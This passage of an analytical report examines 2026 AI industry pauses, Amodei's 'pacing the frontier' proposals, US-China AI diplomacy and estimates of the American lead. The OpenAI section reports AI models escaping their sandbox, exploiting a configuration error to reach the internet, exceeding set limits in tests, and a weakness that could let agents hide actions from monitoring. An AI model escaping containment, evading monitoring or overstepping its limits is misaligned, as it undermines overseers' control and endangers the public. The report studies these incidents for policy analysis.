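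The studies agree less about the effect of falling behind. Only the online game measured it in people, and the result was fragile. The biologists Hill and Stein studied usually didn't know whether they were ahead, so they rushed because a rival might exist, not because they saw one get ahead. The studies also don't show that people in general ignore the size of a danger. That finding comes from one comparison, between a 60% and a 90% chance of losing a few pounds, and players may have treated the two alike because both are so high.

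The studies also suggest that different information would help in different races. About 95% of projects in structural biology had no rival at the same late stage, so an accurate register of who was working on what would probably calm many more teams than it alarmed. Leading AI companies already know that they have close rivals, and knowing the size of the gap more exactly might make them hurry. They could benefit more from reliable evidence of how careful their rivals are, since in the online game a safe move by one player made a safe reply more likely.

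## What AI developers and governments did when safety conflicted with speed

In 2026 the leading AI companies had several chances to act cautiously and see how their rivals responded. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while their rivals kept going, which a company near the front would never do if competition left no room for restraint. But each company chose when to slow down, what to slow and how much to tell the public, so the year is a much less controlled test than an experiment in which paid strangers play a game.

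### Promises that depended on rivals

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic must add as its models become more capable and dangerous. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down while it is alone in front and races again once a rival catches up.

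Anthropic set a different condition in June, when it favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who was sceptical of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." In a trust dilemma it makes sense to promise restraint only if others join in. But a company that doesn't want to commit itself can make the same promise, because it can count on at least one rival to refuse.

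Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and held it back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of the company, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right, Anthropic made one of its biggest sacrifices for safety at about the time it dropped its promise to pause. However, holding back a release doesn't stop a company from training the next model.

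Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees of AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Amodei later used the same phrase for his own plan.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it, and the company moved resources to safety. For two weeks OpenAI stopped preparing its latest models for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to selected customers.

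Anthropic slowed down too. On 31 August it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Two close rivals had held back some of their training at around the same time. Anthropic may not have been responding to its rival's pause, because it had had similar, less severe incidents of its own.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that flaws in its systems let the agents "reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired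 the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

This pause seems to have achieved something, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

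Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days into the pause. OpenAI disclosed the pause only around 25 September, so Anthropic may not have known about it. Even a rival that knew might have needed most of the 11 days to decide how to respond.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it. Two months later, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

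### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the July incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable and equally out of control could do catastrophic damage within six to 12 months.

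Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would permanently give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check what it was doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

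Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. People who favour racing also say that safety research needs capable systems, but Amodei's version of the argument implies that time becomes most valuable once such systems exist.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the same day and promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reports. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security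 concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Musk's version would slow down customers more than developers. It could even make a joint slowdown harder, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model each side has more opportunity to cheat when the lag between building a capability and showing it to rivals is longer.

OpenAI matched the first of Amodei's steps within a day. That step delays companies the least, but even it has been difficult. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the step an excellent commitment but finds that companies have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative before METR published its findings from inside the company in November.

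### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next slowdown is a better test of restraint, because no accident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had in the meantime put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

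The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it is small compared with how much progress has sped up. METR found that capability on well-defined tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before (between 1.3 and 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. If a year's worth of progress now takes six months,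 a six-week delay extends that to seven and a half months, still much faster than before. The true slowdown is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days almost comically short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. In an earlier version of the comparison, Häggström had the driver slowing down to 50.

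Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

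Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of Amodei's essay. Anthropic had mentioned its delay in a share prospectus on 26 October, so Google could have known about it, but probably too late to change its plans. Anthropic itself released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

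On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also argues for shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). This is what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would lead us to expect. OpenAI also plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would give its rivals some of the information about OpenAI that OpenAI says it lacks about them.

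### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and the American government refused to slow down. President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

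On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to press reports. Amodei welcomes it because he sees it as supporting steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Companies can meet its terms by taking more care without slowing down, which is probably why Trump could sign it.

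Beijing also rejected the calls for a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper AI governance. Chinese experts were blunter in the state-run Global Times. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. OpenAI had already slowed down in August and did so again four days after the article appeared.

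The suspicion is still understandable, because Amodei's September essay asked for cooperation with China and also for tighter controls on chip sales to it, which he hoped would widen the American lead. Sakharov thought that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint on the hydrogen bomb as a trick, and an offer to slow down is even easier to see as a trick when it comes with measures to hold the other side back. Amodei answers that any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be so narrow that cheating brought no decisive military advantage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the options Amodei considers, which range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through common tests and a global standards body, to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a limit on the general pace of AI would be much harder to agree on, because the temptation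 to cheat could be enormous.

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, they agreed on what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

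In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this work had begun. The US and China were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, planned alongside a summit on 18 and 19 November, was meant to advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials have held a formal session.

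Nothing on Bessent's list would slow either country down, but the measures could reduce the danger, because governments in past arms races often knew very little about what their rivals were doing. A warning channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack. Learning to test models together would also give the two sides some of the tools they would need to verify a slowdown later.

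### Short pauses in a fast year

| Episode in 2026 | Trigger | What slowed | Duration | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Danger of a new model | Release of Mythos | About 4 months | Released models |
| OpenAI, August | Accident | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, one run longer | Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic, August | Accidents of its own and others' | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training |
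| OpenAI, September | Accident | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, September | Failed internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November | None | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Google released Gemini 4 models |

On a hopeful reading, this shows that AI can be steered. OpenAI stopped training even though no law or treaty required it to and it had a great deal of money at stake. A company in a close race can therefore pause training for a fortnight.

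On the other reading, the pauses changed very little. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and the first covered only part of its training. The company released a new flagship model within a week of ending the first pause. Barnett and colleagues could accept every row of the table, because they have always agreed that people can delay a technology.

Both readings are right about the facts, so the more important question is which cases show how companies would handle a catastrophic risk. Most of these slowdowns followed accidents or failed tests. An accident hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, which gives that company a commercial reason to be careful. In the models of races, it lacks that reason when everyone would share the catastrophe. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that companies can take ordinary precautions while competing, but weak evidence about how a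 company would treat a risk of extinction that had not yet damaged its reputation.

Anthropic's delays are more relevant to that risk, since the company acted before anything had gone wrong with the models. But there were only two delays, and one of them held back a release rather than research. They suggest that a leading company can hold back for weeks or months on its own. They are much weaker evidence that it could do so for the year or two that Amodei wants, especially if a rival overtook it. The sample also leaves out most of the industry, because companies that never considered a pause had nothing to announce.

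### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics think the calls for pacing serve the companies that make them. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and three days later it published its paper on self-improving AI. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay came out 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that each of the year's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

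The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies launch products and raise money so often. If 15 such events were scattered at random through a year, an essay published on a random date would fall within ten days of at least one of them about 60% of the time. The company's share price is also inconclusive. It rose about 8% on the day of the second essay, which suggests investors weren't worried about the delay, but funds that track a share index also had to buy the stock that day.

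Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a different accusation in Freedom Bunker. He says only companies with many lawyers can afford to comply with rules for frontier AI, so the leaders would be writing rules that shut out their competitors. He has a point about companies nearing the frontier, which would have to fund the same tests and waits with less money. But smaller companies would be exempt, and a compulsory wait after each new model would seriously hurt the leading company, since its rivals could use the time to catch up.

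Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants, because we can compare it with the company's public statements. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. The draft would have let a court halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor and that states should mostly be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, since a policy lead had quickly promised to revise the language, or the draft may have been a compromise to win votes. In either case, someone who read only the essays would have had a somewhat too favorable view of what Anthropic was asking for.

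Anthropic's prospectus supports its claim that it delayed training. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors a month before Amodei presented it as an act of responsibility, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. For that reason, even the critic at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic really did delay something. Outsiders still can't tell whether a company has slowed down for safety or is presenting an ordinary delay, such as a late delivery of chips, as a safety measure.

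If a company told embedded evaluators its training dates in advance, they could confirm whether it had postponed a run that was otherwise ready to start. They could also check which research jobs used a new model during its 14-day wait, and publish the log.

A company's behavior would be even more revealing when caution is clearly against its interests. A company that wants only to protect its lead should favor slowing everyone down while it is ahead and lose interest once it falls behind, but one that is mainly worried about catastrophe should still want a slowdown when it is second, though it may not be able to sustain one on its own. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its next model is safe enough to start training. Extending the delay while Google or OpenAI is clearly ahead would be much harder to explain as self-interest than anything either company did in 2026.

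## Estimates of what slowing down would cost the leading country

Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, saw even less room to slow down. He put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. How much a slowdown would set back the leading country depends on the size of its lead, how much it slows, and what the follower does in the meantime.

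Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and halves its pace for a year, so that it makes six months' worth of progress. If the follower keeps its old pace, it makes 12 months' worth, and the lead shrinks to one month. If the follower slows by a quarter because it has less to copy, it makes nine months' worth, and the lead is four months. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the two sides run at fractions *a* and *b* of their normal pace for *T* months, the lead becomes

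*L* + (*a* − *b*)*T*.

The table shows the lead in months after a year in which the leader runs at half pace.

| Lead at the start | Follower's pace unchanged | Follower slows by a quarter | Follower slows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The follower overtakes the leader in only one of these nine cases. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the leader would have to work at half pace for two years to gain even one. A seven-month lead would then shrink to one month if the follower slowed by a quarter. If the follower didn't slow at all, the leader would end up five months behind.

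### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index of AI capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' performance on hacking tasks alone. Two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

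Timing therefore explains part of the difference from Epoch's figure, since Epoch averages over about three years and AISI's latest figure describes two recent models. The choice of test matters too. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind, but on a simulated attack on a company network it did worse than an American model released seven months before it. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, put V4-Pro about eight months behind on its own benchmarks. AISI was also comparing downloadable models with private ones, so it would miss a better Chinese model that was kept private.

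Estimates differ most for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it about 1.5 months behind the leading US models on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Kimi K3 is unusually good.

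These figures say how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A leader thinking of slowing down needs to know something else, which is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimates 11 months from its announcement in April 2026. That is much longer than the backward-looking gap because Mythos was a large jump. On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users couldn't get the same performance.)

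Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is much less useful. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites Stanford University's AI Index for the claim that the gap has "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% difference on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. If they work like chess ratings, people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

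All the estimates in months are based on public release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though its headline figure of six to seven months doesn't seem to include this adjustment.

### What a follower gains from a leader

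ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The estimate comes mainly from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that Chinese companies recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

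Distillation is cheap because a model that imitates the leader's can skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes up more than half of American companies' computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own best model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

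ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy, and lists other ways in which they benefit:

- They can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, without paying for the experiments that failed.
- They can buy specialised training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price.
- They can read blog posts about promising techniques or pick up ideas that leak out at parties in San Francisco.
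- Spies can steal research secrets or the models themselves.
- They can use American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

A leader also shows others which direction is worth taking. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who claims that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022.

ChinaTalk's figures happen to support the assumption that a follower would slow by a quarter. Suppose a follower would be 14 months behind without copying, and copying always halves the gap, so the actual gap is seven months. If the leader then runs at half pace for a year, the follower's own work gains six months on it. The gap would now be eight months without copying, and is four months with it. The leader advanced six months and the gap shrank by three, so the follower made nine months of progress instead of 12.

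But a follower that copies the leader might keep its old pace until it has nearly caught up, even if the leader slows down. If it is seven months behind, it still has seven months of American work to learn from. It would then draw level but find it hard to get ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models partly because he thought distillation could close the gap but was unlikely to let them surpass the leader. The difficulty of getting ahead by copying is reassuring for anyone who fears a Chinese lead, but less so for Amodei, who wants to keep the American lead as large as possible.

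### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. In the first, a government limits what developers put into research, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. By IFP's figures, a 16-to-one advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of their lead, not counting any effect on copying. Under a fixed cap, they would lose about three more months each time Chinese laboratories doubled their computing power.

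Alternatively, developers could keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have older models to copy. In the example above, suppose American companies hold every model for an extra six months. A Chinese company whose own work leaves it 14 months behind the best American internal model would be eight months behind the newest public one, and copying would halve that gap to four months. It would still be ten months behind the internal model, three months further than without the delay. Press reports based on public models would nevertheless suggest that China was catching up.

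ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as pacing because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A delay gives companies time to run tests, but it doesn't prevent a model from escaping its sandbox before release. It could also make a joint slowdown harder, as could Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public.

### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the United States' lead of a few months matters less than its advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. By pacing he means running research below full speed while still deploying AI throughout the economy.

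His argument starts with the computing power of a leading American laboratory, which is about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Doubling the number of computers doesn't double the speed of research, because some experiments have to wait for others. He therefore estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same square-root rule, a laboratory could give up three-quarters of its research computing and still do research half as fast. The American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with a little under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

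Even if China matched the United States in AI capability, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its AI. Parrack thinks there would then be several AI defenders for every attacker. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units to China's 0.5). That ratio somewhat overstates the US advantage in AI workers, because Chinese models are often cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Prices include profit, so they only roughly indicate how much computing power a model uses, and American companies could deploy cheaper models too.

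Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

He considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't. By his numbers, this is serious. Four Chinese laboratories working as one would have slightly more computing power than a leading American one. Under the square-root rule, they would do research only about 7% faster than an American laboratory at full speed, but an American laboratory at half pace would lose a seven-month lead in about a year. The United States still has far more computing power in total, so the answer would be to let American companies pool some of theirs, which probably needs the government's help with competition law.

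Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticised the American government for repeatedly acting too late, but judged that the controls had still slowed China substantially. A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres abroad that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to IFP figures in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If Parrack's ratio counts these chips, closing both routes would raise it from nine to one to about 16 to one. However, middlemen may find data centres in other countries, and a large stock of American H200 chips is reportedly in Hong Kong, so smuggling and renting could recover within months. China's own chip industry is a slower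 threat. Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that believes it is seven months ahead when it is only four could slow down for a year and fall behind. Parrack suggests the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's. This would help because American spending would rise automatically if China's did, but governments have misjudged rivals' efforts before, and Chinese spending on AI is partly secret.

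Parrack's numbers also conflict with ChinaTalk's. If 3.5 to one is the right ratio for comparing laboratories, IFP's three months per doubling gives a lead of about six months, which is roughly what Epoch measures. Copying would then explain almost nothing, and Chinese developers would have little reason to slow down when American ones did. Other writers convert computing power into time differently. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. The AI Futures Project assumes a fivefold advantage and expects China to be three to six months behind, or 1.3 to 2.6 months per doubling. However, its figure is a forecast of the actual gap, so it includes the effect of any copying.

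### Ways to lose the lead anyway

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal the leading models. An American company could also publish a model for anyone to download, and nobody could then recall it. Neither danger is a strong reason to go faster, because a thief would just get a better model. Slowing down would improve security only if companies used the extra time to work on it.

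A small lead may matter more if AI speeds up AI research. If research doubles in speed once a country's systems reach some level, a leader that gets there seven months before its rival makes 14 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival arrives. If the leader has let its lead shrink to one month, it makes only two months' worth. If the rival gets there first, the rival has the advantage. Parrack expects the acceleration to favour whoever has more computers to run AI researchers on, so a one-month American lead would matter more than a one-month Chinese lead. If both points are true, the worst time to give up a lead would be just before the acceleration starts, which is also when safety researchers would most want the time.

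A slowdown could also be hard to reverse. If a government only makes companies move computing power from research to serving customers, they can move it back within days. If it stops them from building data centres, they will need a year or more to make up the loss, and by then some of their researchers may have left. Legislators who passed a limit would also have to agree to lift it. These are good reasons to prefer a cap on research to a cap on construction, and to decide in advance what conditions would end it.

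Measures meant to protect the American lead might also help China in the longer run. Hindustan Times warns that American companies may regret shutting out Chinese ones, which would then have to learn to do without them. That would take time, which a slowdown would give the Chinese companies.

### What it means to lead

These estimates leave open which kind of lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country should lead in, since one country can have the best model while another has more robots, factories or trained engineers. China, for instance, installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. He wants anyone who claims a lead to say whether it holds outside benchmarks, whether the other side has countermeasures, whether the country can deploy the technology at scale, and whether the lead will outlast the next model release.

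Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei warns in one part of his essay that AI could escape human control, but assumes in another that it would obey Beijing. He also points out that a very large American lead could frighten China into acting while it still can, for example against Taiwan, so the largest possible lead may not be the safest.

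Nobody seems to know how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead first, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks they rely instead on fears about Chinese talent, electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Such advantages might matter over a decade, but they can't make much difference during a slowdown of a year or two. If officials never say what lead would be enough, they can keep postponing the slowdown however far ahead the country gets.

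### What data would help

The estimate of 13 to 14 months assumes no copying, a situation nobody has observed. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. The estimate could easily be wrong by several months in either direction. It also measures how far behind China would be after a long time without American help, but a leader needs to know how quickly China would slow down.

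Events in late 2026 may provide a better test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Z.AI has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of such defences, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

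The new chip rule arrived at almost the same time as the defences, so either could cause a slowdown in China. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers a way to tell the two causes apart. He expects the loss of distillation to delay updates to existing models first, and the loss of computing power to delay the large training runs behind new flagships. Researchers could also compare companies. ByteDance has banned distillation and is believed to have a large stock of chips, so it should suffer least, and Moonshot most.

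American companies could tell an evaluator when they finish each model, which would show how much the public gap understates the real one. Better counts of the computing power each laboratory uses for research would settle whether 3.5 or 16 is the right ratio.

Based on the trend up to July 2026, before the new defences and the chip rule, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview's score around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If no Chinese model has done so by the end of June, Chinese progress probably depended heavily on American models and chips. If one does so on schedule while the defences and the rule are still working, a leader that slows down should expect its follower to continue at full speed.
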